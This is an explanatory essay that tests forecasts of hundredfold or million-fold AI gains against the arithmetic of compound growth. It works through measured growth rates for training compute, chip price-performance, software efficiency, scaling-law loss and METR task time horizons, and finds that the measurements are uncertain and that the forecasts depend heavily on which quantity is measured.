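# Do exponential growth trends support forecasts of hundredfold gains in AI within a few years?

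## The forecast and the arithmetic of compound growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so each year's increase is larger than the last. Several measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have grown roughly this way for a decade or more, including the amount of computation developers use to train a model. Some forecasters take a yearly rate of improvement from such trends, compound it over several future years, often multiply together the results for several technologies, and conclude that AI will soon be a hundred or even a million times better than today.

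Such forecasts come from researchers, industry and government. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fit a curve to data for 2019 to 2025 and find that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. They write that at this pace AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the training computation of the largest models of 2025. In February 2023, the chipmaker Nvidia forecast a million-fold gain within ten years, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT*. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, forecast a million-fold gain within four years.

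### Rates, factors and doubling times

Suppose a technology improves by 25 percent a year. After one year it is 1.25 times as good as at the start, and after two years 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 times as good. For a growth rate g, as a fraction, the gain after n years is

(1 + g)^n

and the number 1 + g is the growth factor. At 25 percent a year the gain is 3.05-fold in five years and 9.3-fold in ten. Compounding accounts for most of this. If the technology gained only a quarter of its *starting* level each year, ten years would bring it to 3.5 times that level, and a hundredfold gain would take 396 years.

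Solving the formula for n gives the number of years needed for a gain of size G: n = ln G / ln(1 + g). At 25 percent a year, a hundredfold gain takes ln 100 / ln 1.25 = 20.6 years. Setting G to 2 gives the doubling time, which at this rate is 3.1 years. A hundredfold gain takes about 6.6 doublings at any constant growth rate.

Large gains are often counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A hundredfold gain is two orders of magnitude and a million-fold gain is six. A technology that improves by 25 percent a year gains just under a tenth of an order of magnitude annually. Most charts in this debate use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant rate is a straight line on such a chart, which is easy to extend. On an ordinary scale, the same data stay close to the bottom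 for years and then rise steeply. People tend to expect linear change, as O'Neill and colleagues point out, and so they underestimate how much steady percentage growth adds up to over time. A logarithmic chart corrects for this, but it also makes another factor of ten look like a small extension of the line.

The size of the forecast gain also depends on the starting point. On the trend that O'Neill and colleagues fit, AI in 2030 will be roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The same trend makes it only 200 times as capable as GPT-5, released in 2025.

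Some researchers write the law with continuous compounding. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, give the performance of a technology as Q(t) = Q₀e^(k(t − t₀)), where the constant k varies by technology. The two forms agree if k = ln(1 + g), so growth of 25 percent a year corresponds to a k of 0.223. Using 0.25 for k instead gives growth of 28.4 percent a year and a hundredfold gain after 18.4 years. This discrepancy is small, but it widens quickly at higher rates. A k of 2 means a yearly factor of 7.4, whereas a growth rate of 200 percent means a factor of 3.

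In the same study, Singh and colleagues sorted United States patents into 1,757 technology domains and estimated how fast each one improves. They had measured performance for only 30 technologies, and inferred the other rates from how central each domain's patents are in the patent citation network. The average estimate was about 19 percent a year, and 82.7 percent of the domains fell below 25 percent. The fastest twenty all involved software. An improvement rate of 25 percent a year is therefore faster than the estimates for most technologies, but a hundredfold gain at that rate would still take about two decades.

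### Getting from twenty years to a few

A hundredfold gain in five years requires an annual growth factor of 100^(1/5), or 2.51, which is growth of 151 percent a year. In three years it requires a factor of 4.64, or 364 percent a year. A forecaster who starts from growth of 25 percent a year has two ways to make up the difference.

One way to reach a hundredfold gain within a few years is to multiply several smaller gains. Suppose that AI depends on five components, such as chip performance, algorithms, data, the number of chips and the length of training runs, that each improves by 25 percent a year, and that the gains multiply. The combined gain is then 1.25^5, or a factor of 3.05 a year, which reaches a hundredfold in 4.1 years. With more components it takes less time: 10.3 years with two, 6.9 with three and just under three with seven. After five years, each of the five components is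 only about three times better than at the start, but their product is 265 times its starting value.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained his company's past gains in this way. Moore's law, the long-run doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, would have delivered a hundredfold gain in a decade "in its best days", PC Gamer quotes him as saying. He put the actual improvement in AI processing at a million-fold, and credited new processors, systems, interconnects and algorithms together. A hundredfold gain per decade is 58 percent a year; a million-fold gain per decade is a factor of 4 a year. (Huang's version of Moore's law is a generous one, with a doubling about every 18 months. The more usual two years gives only a 32-fold gain per decade.)

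The standard form of this multiplication in AI research is *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through software progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as the reduction, through better algorithms or data, in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a developer uses ten times as many operations as before, and better software makes each of them worth three of the old ones, effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

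*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, extends the method further. It multiplies growth in training compute of 4.5× a year by efficiency gains of 3× a year to estimate that effective compute grows more than tenfold annually. Including a further 3× for improvements made after the main training run, an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic, raises the total to more than thirtyfold. In a separate calculation, it multiplies growth of 2.5× a year in the hardware available for running models by a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running them. This gives 25× annual growth in the "AI population", the number of copies that could run at once.

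The other way is to start from a much higher rate. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, so it passes a hundredfold in under four years and a thousandfold in under six, without multiplying components. Epoch AI's thousandfold increase in training compute also follows from a single trend, growth of four to five times a year, which takes between 4.3 and 5 years. Most forecasts of very large gains combine the two methods by multiplying components that are already growing several-fold a year.

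### Percentages and multiples

Figures of 25 percent, 2.5× and 25× a year all appear in this debate and are easy to confuse. Percentages are growth rates, and figures with a multiplication sign are growth factors. Subtracting one from a factor and multiplying the result by a hundred gives the rate in percent.

| Figure | Growth rate | Doubling time | Gain in five years | Time to a hundredfold gain |
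|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent a year | 25% | 3.1 years | 3.05× | 20.6 years |
| 2.5× a year | 150% | 9 months | 98× | 5.0 years |
| 25× a year | 2,400% | 2.6 months | 9.8 million× | 1.4 years |

Careful sources state a growth rate in more than one form. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter as 2.5× a year, a doubling every 9 months and 0.40 orders of magnitude a year. Popular writing is less consistent. The Substack essay *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* lists a fall in the cost of running a model of "around 40x per year" alongside a rise in chip performance per dollar of "37% per year". The two figures look similar, but the first amounts to a hundredfold gain in 15 months and the second to a hundredfold gain in nearly 15 years.

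Compounding also magnifies rounding errors. Another Substack essay, *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, gives the doubling time for the length of AI tasks as seven months, but then rounds this to two doublings a year, or twenty in a decade, which would be a million-fold increase. At seven months each, only about seventeen doublings fit in a decade, and the increase is roughly 145,000-fold, a seventh of the essay's figure.

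According to the essay, progress would stay explosive even if the trends slowed "by a factor of, say, five". For something that grows 25× a year, this could mean growing 5× a year, which gives a hundredfold gain in just under three years. It could equally mean that each doubling takes five times as long, which gives growth of 1.9× a year and a hundredfold gain in a little over seven years.

### Why forecasters extrapolate

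Forecasters often start by assuming that a past growth rate will continue. Epoch AI recommends this as the baseline for forecasting AI, after measuring the past growth and looking into its causes, unless there is an obvious reason the growth should not continue. Exponential curves are the natural candidates because they arise whenever growth is proportional to the current amount. Investment is one example, since larger returns pay for larger outlays. Invention may be another, because in one explanation cited by Singh and colleagues, new technologies combine existing ideas, so a larger stock of ideas allows more combinations. They also cite studies since 1965 that found many technologies improved at roughly constant yearly rates over long periods, with random departures from the trend.

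In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that the method uses observable data and has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, citing Moore's law. Separate trends can also be used to check one another. The method's weakness, they say, is that it assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

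Another argument for extrapolation is that a low present level is poor evidence against a large future one when the quantity doubles every few months. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* illustrates this with the early weeks of COVID-19, when some commentators took comfort from the few hundred cases outside China, while people who looked at the growth rate expected millions. The essay acknowledges that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for the virus.

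### The argument in four premises

The 25 percent version is best read as an example of a general argument, with numbers chosen for convenience. The argument is that several components of AI each improve at some yearly rate, and that these gains, compounded over a few years and multiplied together, will make AI at least a hundred times better. This conclusion depends on four premises.

1. **The component rates are measured correctly.** Small differences in a yearly rate become large ones after compounding. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, an older forecasting tool, put the growth of investment in large training runs between 2015 and 2022 at anywhere from 25.9 to 151.3 percent a year. The low end implies a hundredfold increase in 20 years and the high end implies one in five.

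2. **The measured quantities stand for what people mean by better AI.** Epoch AI's thousandfold increase for 2030 is an increase in computation, which is an input. The thousandfold increase of O'Neill and colleagues is in the difficulty of tasks that models complete, which they read as capability. "A hundred times better" needs a quantity of which there can be a hundred times as much, and it has to be one that people care about.

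3. **The rates persist over the forecast horizon**, the number of years ahead that the forecast looks. With five components at 25 percent, all five have to keep up their pace for about four years. A single component at that rate has to do so for two decades.

4. **The gains are separate and multiply.** Twice as many chips, each twice as fast, perform four times as many operations. The premise extends this to all the components of the forecast, and it requires that none of their gains already forms part of another's figure.

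A forecast from one fast trend, like that of O'Neill and colleagues, needs only the first three. The 25 percent version needs all four and depends most on the last, because without the multiplication a hundredfold gain would take 20.6 years instead of 4.1.

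## How fast the components of AI have been improving

Most inputs to AI have been growing much faster than 25 percent a year. The first premise depends on how far the measured rates can be trusted, which is a harder question.

Epoch AI publishes the broadest set of measurements. It estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how much inference (running trained models) the world's AI chips can do for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) tracks the speed, memory and price of NVIDIA's datacenter chips from the mid-2000s to 2025.

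| Component | Unit | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | Operations per training run | Since 2020 | 5× | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training | Dollars per training run | Not stated | 3.5× | Epoch AI |
| AI chips sold each quarter | Combined computing power | Since 2024 | 2.5× | Epoch AI |
| Capacity of all AI chips sold to date to run agents | Requests served at once | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6× | Li |
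| Peak speed of the same chips | 8-bit operations per second | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6× | Li |
| Chip price-performance | Bit-operations per second per 2025 dollar | 2023 to 2025 | 1.49× | Epoch AI |
| Speed of Nvidia data-centre chips | 16-bit operations per second | Mid-2000s to 2025 | 1.62× | *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* |
| Memory of Nvidia data-centre chips | Size and bandwidth | Mid-2000s to 2025 | 1.23× | *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* |

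The annual growth rates in the last two rows are calculated from doubling times of 1.43 years for speed and 3.3 to 3.4 years for memory. Memory, at 23 percent a year, is the only component in the table that grows at close to the 25 percent used in the worked example. At the rates in the table, a hundredfold gain takes about 22 years for memory and nine and a half years for speed.

Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4× to 6× for the annual growth of training compute. That range is narrow for this subject, but over five years 4× compounds to about 1,000-fold and 6× to almost 7,800-fold.

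### Technology and spending

Training compute can double because developers buy twice as many chips or because each chip does twice as much work for the same price, but only the second is an improvement in technology. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to more chips, longer training runs, and more powerful and cost-effective chips. The first two mostly require more spending.

Training compute has grown 5× a year and training cost 3.5× a year, so compute per dollar has grown about 1.4× a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth in training compute. At these rates, training compute rises a hundredfold in a little under three years, while the cost of a training run rises 36-fold and compute per dollar rises 2.8-fold.

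Figures for individual companies look similar. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about 4× a year, so more efficient hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1.3 a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

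The total computing power of chips sold each year has grown through both higher spending and better chips, but the contribution of each varies from year to year. Epoch AI's quarterly data on 24 types of chip add up to sales of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Spending tripled in 2024, while the average dollar bought only 23 percent more performance than the year before. In 2025, spending rose by 63 percent and performance per dollar by 91 percent. Computing power sold more than tripled in both years, mainly because of higher spending in 2024 and better chips in 2025.

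Even price-performance reflects more than technology, because prices include the seller's profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But the TPU's price in the data is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. If spending moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, average performance per dollar would rise even if the technology hadn't improved. The performance figures are also peak speeds from specification sheets, and chips often run real workloads much more slowly.

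The 4.6× growth in capacity for running agents also combines purchases with better hardware, and much of it reflects purchases because it covers all chips sold to date. It exceeds the 2.6× growth in peak speed because newer chips are much better suited to this work. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade report, explains that Li's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each request comes with 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends heavily on memory and on the speed at which chips exchange data. By this measure, one GB300 is worth eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips, a much larger advantage than it has in peak speed. However, the index is a calculation, and when Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

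### How 25 percent compares with other technologies

Excluding growth in spending, hardware's rates of improvement range from about 20 to 60 percent a year. The patent study by Singh, Triulzi and Magee helps show how unusual these rates are.

Singh and colleagues defined their domains by finding overlaps between the United States and international patent classification systems. Patents that fall into matching classes of both systems probably serve the same function and draw on the same knowledge. The domains cover 97 percent of all United States patents. Among the 30 technologies with measured rates of improvement, those with more central patents had improved faster, and Singh and colleagues used this relationship to predict the rates for all the others.

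The estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8 percent, for software that manages client-server networks. At the lowest rate, a hundredfold gain would take about 245 years. More than four in five domains improve by less than 25 percent a year, so the median is also below 25 percent. It is probably below the average of 19 percent too, because a few very fast domains pull the average up. Chip price-performance, at 49 percent, is in the fastest fifth.

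The top of the range is the least reliable part. A 2021 version of the study, which MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* describes, lowers the highest rate to 216 percent and assigns it to a different domain. The 30 measured technologies account for less than 15 percent of patents, and Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, made such measurements in software. Yet the fastest estimates are all for software, so there is little to check them against. (The researchers have also founded a company to sell predictions made with the method.)

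High rates are also easy to misread, because a percentage can be a continuous rate, k, or an ordinary yearly growth rate. The fastest domain's 228.8 percent means improvement by a factor of 9.9 a year if it is a value of k, and 3.3 if it is an ordinary growth rate. MIT News gives the Moore's law rate for integrated chips as 36.5 percent in one place and 42 percent in another. These may be the same rate in different notation, since doubling every two years is a k of 35 percent or growth of 41 percent a year.

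### How the choice of data changes the rate

The 49 percent annual growth in price-performance is an average over two different periods. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100 percent a year when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. To calculate the average, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the chips sold each quarter by the total spent on them, then fits an exponential trend to the twelve quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The 90 percent interval is 36 to 66 percent.

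Extrapolating from the first period alone would put a hundredfold gain 79 years away, while extrapolating from the second alone would put it less than seven years away. The second period may already have been ending when the data stop. By a calculation from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the average dollar bought only 2 or 3 percent more performance in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 percent a year, which differs from the fitted trend because the fit also takes account of the flat stretch in the middle.

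Measuring over a longer period evens out differences between chip generations. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 was at its launch in 2016, which is again about 49 percent a year over nine years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds that release prices doubled about every five years. Combined with the paper's figure for 16-bit speed, this implies that speed per dollar grew about 41 percent a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, by Rahman (2024) in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, was lower still, at about 30 percent. A hundredfold gain takes 17.6 years at 30 percent a year and 11.5 years at 49 percent, a difference of about six years even though this component is relatively well measured.

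Chip generations affect the figures for running agents even more. Much of the change from Nvidia's Hopper generation to Blackwell happened in the year to mid-2026, and by the end of that period Blackwell chips supplied about 73 percent of the world's capacity for running agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The step from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied capacity per chip by eight, and Epoch AI expects the next step, to the Vera Rubin VR200, to multiply it by about 2.2. Compounding the 4.6× growth over several years would assume a change as large as Blackwell every year.

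The growth rate of chip sales depends on the years measured. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of new chips grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, a slowdown that matters for how long the trend can last. A hundredfold gain would take 2.6 years at the 2023 rate and five years at the later one. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the whole stock of chips, rather than new sales alone, has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. A forecaster could correctly cite any of these three rates.

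The most important choice in estimating the growth of training compute is which models to include. In early 2025, Epoch AI put growth at 4.1× a year for notable AI models of all kinds, 4.2× for frontier models (the largest of their time), and 5× for frontier language models. Over five years, the lowest rate compounds to about 1,160-fold and the highest to 3,125-fold. The highest rate may well be right for forecasts about language models, but it comes from the part of the field where investment has grown fastest.

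### Software progress

Software may be improving faster than any other component of AI, but its progress is the hardest to measure. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, collects the published estimates and explains how researchers arrive at them. Each estimate requires the training compute, release date and some capability score for a set of models. Companies often keep training compute secret, and few tests can compare models over many years because models soon reach the top of most tests.

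One way to measure software progress is to track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed capability. The researcher picks a narrow range of scores, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fits a line to measure how quickly the requirement falls. If the first such model took 10²⁴ operations and one a year later took 10²³, software progress was 10× a year.

This method's weakness is that each line usually rests on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two models implies a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million-fold a year (5¹²). But the difference could just mean that one company was more efficient than the other that summer.

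The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. In a simple version, a model's score S depends on its training compute C and its release date t, in years:

S = a + b log₁₀ C + c t

Here b is the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds to the score, and c is the number of points a year of better software adds at the same compute. A developer can therefore reach the same score a year later with 10^(c/b) times less compute, and this factor is the rate of software progress.

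Compute has grown steadily over time, so the data do not clearly separate b from c. Suppose the best score rises by 12 points a year while training compute grows 5× a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If tenfold compute is worth 10 points, compute explains 7 of the 12 points and software the other 5, so software progress is 10^0.5, or 3.2× a year. If tenfold compute is worth only 5 points, software explains 8.5 points, and software progress is 10^1.7, or 50× a year. Both versions fit the best models' scores equally well. Only models trained with unusually much or little compute for their time can help decide between them, and there are few of them.

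The essay's survey includes four studies mainly about pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They are Ho et al. (2024, 2025), Scher (2025), and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

| Study | Method | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues 2024 | Statistical model and fitted lines | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× |
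| Ho and colleagues 2025 | Main approach | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues 2025 | Direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Ho and colleagues 2025 | Ordinary least squares | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Scher 2025 | Fitted lines | 16× | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are 95 percent intervals, Scher's is an 80 percent interval, and others show the spread across model families or observations. The error bars in the essay's chart run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The central estimates are much closer together, at 3× to 20×, but the three methods in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues alone give estimates that span most of that range.

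Scher's estimate depends heavily on the averaging method and on individual models. Scher fitted lines at different capability levels, and their median is 16× a year, while a weighted average gives 57×, partly because one line implies 30,000×. Critics objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 had used so much compute for their capabilities that any later model matching them would look very efficient. Leaving both out does not change the median. It lowers the weighted average to 44×, a smaller drop than the critics expected but still a large one for two models to cause.

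The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. This is the author's personal judgement, not an official Epoch AI estimate, and the author admits that the number might be different on another day. It is also meant to cover *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw text model into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason step by step. The four studies capture this stage poorly because companies publish little about how much compute they spend on it, and that is one reason to go above most of the studies' central estimates. Early reasoning models, for instance, brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on tests of science and mathematics.

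Quite different methods, along with statements from AI companies, point to software progress of several-fold a year. A fairly clean comparison is between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3, which used about the same amount of training compute. gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Using the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models, the essay estimates software progress of 2× to 5× a year. This supports fast progress, although it is below the best guess.

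One statistical objection is that an earlier paper by the essay's author assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which is clearly untrue. Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the paper's estimate. The essay's author calls this potentially quite devastating. Developers also train models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure capability. To the extent that the improvement on tests does not carry over to other work, the estimates are too high, though the author would lower them only slightly.

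Another objection is that a rate of 10× a year implies too large a gain over a long period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate training should have become about a million times more efficient between them. Their designs do not look different enough for that, although DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, and has different variants of some other components. The essay suggests that most of the gain came from better training data, and some of the rest from a few algorithms whose benefits grow with the scale of training. Its author is not convinced that these explanations add up to a factor of a million.

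Some gains from better data are hard to interpret because the data come from other models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 3 percent of the compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so this appears as a gain of more than thirtyfold, even though somebody had to train the large model first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it does not let the leading developer reach a new one with the same compute. Forecasts of effective compute depend on how much further a developer at the frontier can get, and a rate measured at a fixed capability may overstate that considerably.

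The evidence therefore supports Premise 1 reasonably well for training compute, where the yearly growth factor is uncertain by about 20 percent either way, but poorly for software. Software alone would deliver a hundredfold gain in 6.6 years at the low end of the essay's interval and in 14 months at the high end. Forethought assumed that software improves 3× a year and estimated that effective compute grows 13.5× a year. Replacing the 3× with the essay's interval changes that estimate to between 9× and 225× a year.

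The cost of running a model is just as hard to express as a single rate. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It puts the fall at between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the performance milestone. At those rates, a hundredfold reduction takes between about eight months and two years.

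## What a hundredfold gain would be a gain in

The second premise is that the quantities forecasters measure represent what people mean by better AI. "A hundred times better" could mean at least four things: a hundred times as much input, such as training compute; the same result at a hundredth of the cost; a hundredfold rise in some measure of what models can do; or a hundredfold rise in the economic or scientific value of their work.

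Inputs and costs are the easiest of these to count, and both are changing fast enough for a hundredfold gain within about three years, but neither measures what a model can do. If the price of running a model falls to a hundredth, a user can ask it a hundred times as many questions for the same money, but the answers will be no better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly argues in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because many people or models could split them up and solve them separately. Cheaper computing lets models do more work, but whether it also lets them do harder work depends on how capability changes as inputs grow.

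### From compute to error

Scaling laws describe part of that response. They are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size and to the compute and data used to train it. The error is usually the *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

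In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a power law to the relationship between loss and compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the training compute and α is about 0.05. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or 0.79, a reduction of about a fifth. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

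Later laws include a floor. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, because text is partly unpredictable. If a developer divides compute between model size and data in the best proportion, these exponents imply that a hundredfold increase roughly halves the part of the loss above E. But for Chinchilla, the model trained in that study, E makes up 1.69 of a total loss of about 1.94, so the total would fall by only 6 or 7 percent. With a floor this high, no amount of compute could make the error a hundred times smaller.

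The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that these are extremely poor returns. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year, it will take 8.6 years to achieve the millionfold increase that halves the error under the 2020 law. If training costs also keep growing 3.5× a year, a training run will by then cost nearly 50,000 times as much. Whether a forecaster sees an enormous gain or a modest one therefore depends on whether they measure compute or error.

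The usual reply is that a small fall in error can bring a large gain in useful ability. The best evidence is in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of several OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. The loss fell by 23 percent from the first model to the last, which is close to what the 2020 law would predict from a hundredfold increase in compute (though the law was fitted to different text). Most people would consider the improvement from the original ChatGPT to a model that does original mathematics much larger than 23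 percent.

The reply answers anyone who treats loss as a direct measure of ability. It is less useful to a forecaster, because a scaling law predicts the loss but not the abilities that come with it. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be.

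The loss also does not reflect some of the largest recent gains. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. According to OpenAI, step-by-step reasoning does not lower the loss either. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more.

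In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fit two straight lines to OpenAI's data. They find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Measures based on tests show rapid AI progress well before 2026, whereas loss alone would suggest slow progress for more than three years and then a sharp acceleration.

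### Straight lines and exponentials

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of tests into one number for each model. To cover more years than any single test can, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, which lets it compare two models that never took the same test.

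The formula depends only on the differences between capabilities and difficulties, so adding 1,000 to all of them would leave the predicted scores unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixed it by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The 20-point gap is meaningful, but the ratio of the two scores does not make GPT-5 15 percent more capable, just as a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as one at 10.

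Progress on this index is linear. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, finds that the acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models alone and that Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can tell whether an answer is right.

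METR's task time horizon, by contrast, grows exponentially. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as a way to express the abilities of AI in human terms. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, using expert estimates where it has no reliable times. It then runs each model several times on every task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* puts the number at about eight runs in the original study, and METR now uses six. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

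P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80 percent.

This is the ECI formula with C replaced by the logarithm of h, D by the logarithm of t, and a by b. Epoch AI leaves capability on a logarithmic kind of scale, while METR converts it back into minutes and hours. A gain of a fixed number of points a year on Epoch AI's scale can therefore be the same progress as a gain of a fixed percentage a year on METR's.

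The data fit this reading fairly well. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon, according to the Substack essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, a sevenfold increase. A hundredfold increase would correspond to about 33 points. The same models' progress therefore looks steady on the ECI chart but explosive when measured by time horizon.

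Success rates on real work show the same ambiguity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. The success rate doubled, while the failure rate fell by less than a third, from 77 to 54 percent. The odds of success, which grow exponentially in both formulas above, rose 2.9-fold. Only the odds could rise a hundredfold from here, because a success rate of 46 percent can only slightly more than double before it reaches 100 percent.

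### A hundredfold longer time horizon

The fastest current estimate, from METR's November 2026 update, is that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. The best public models reach about 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend held for two years, the best public models would reach 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work.

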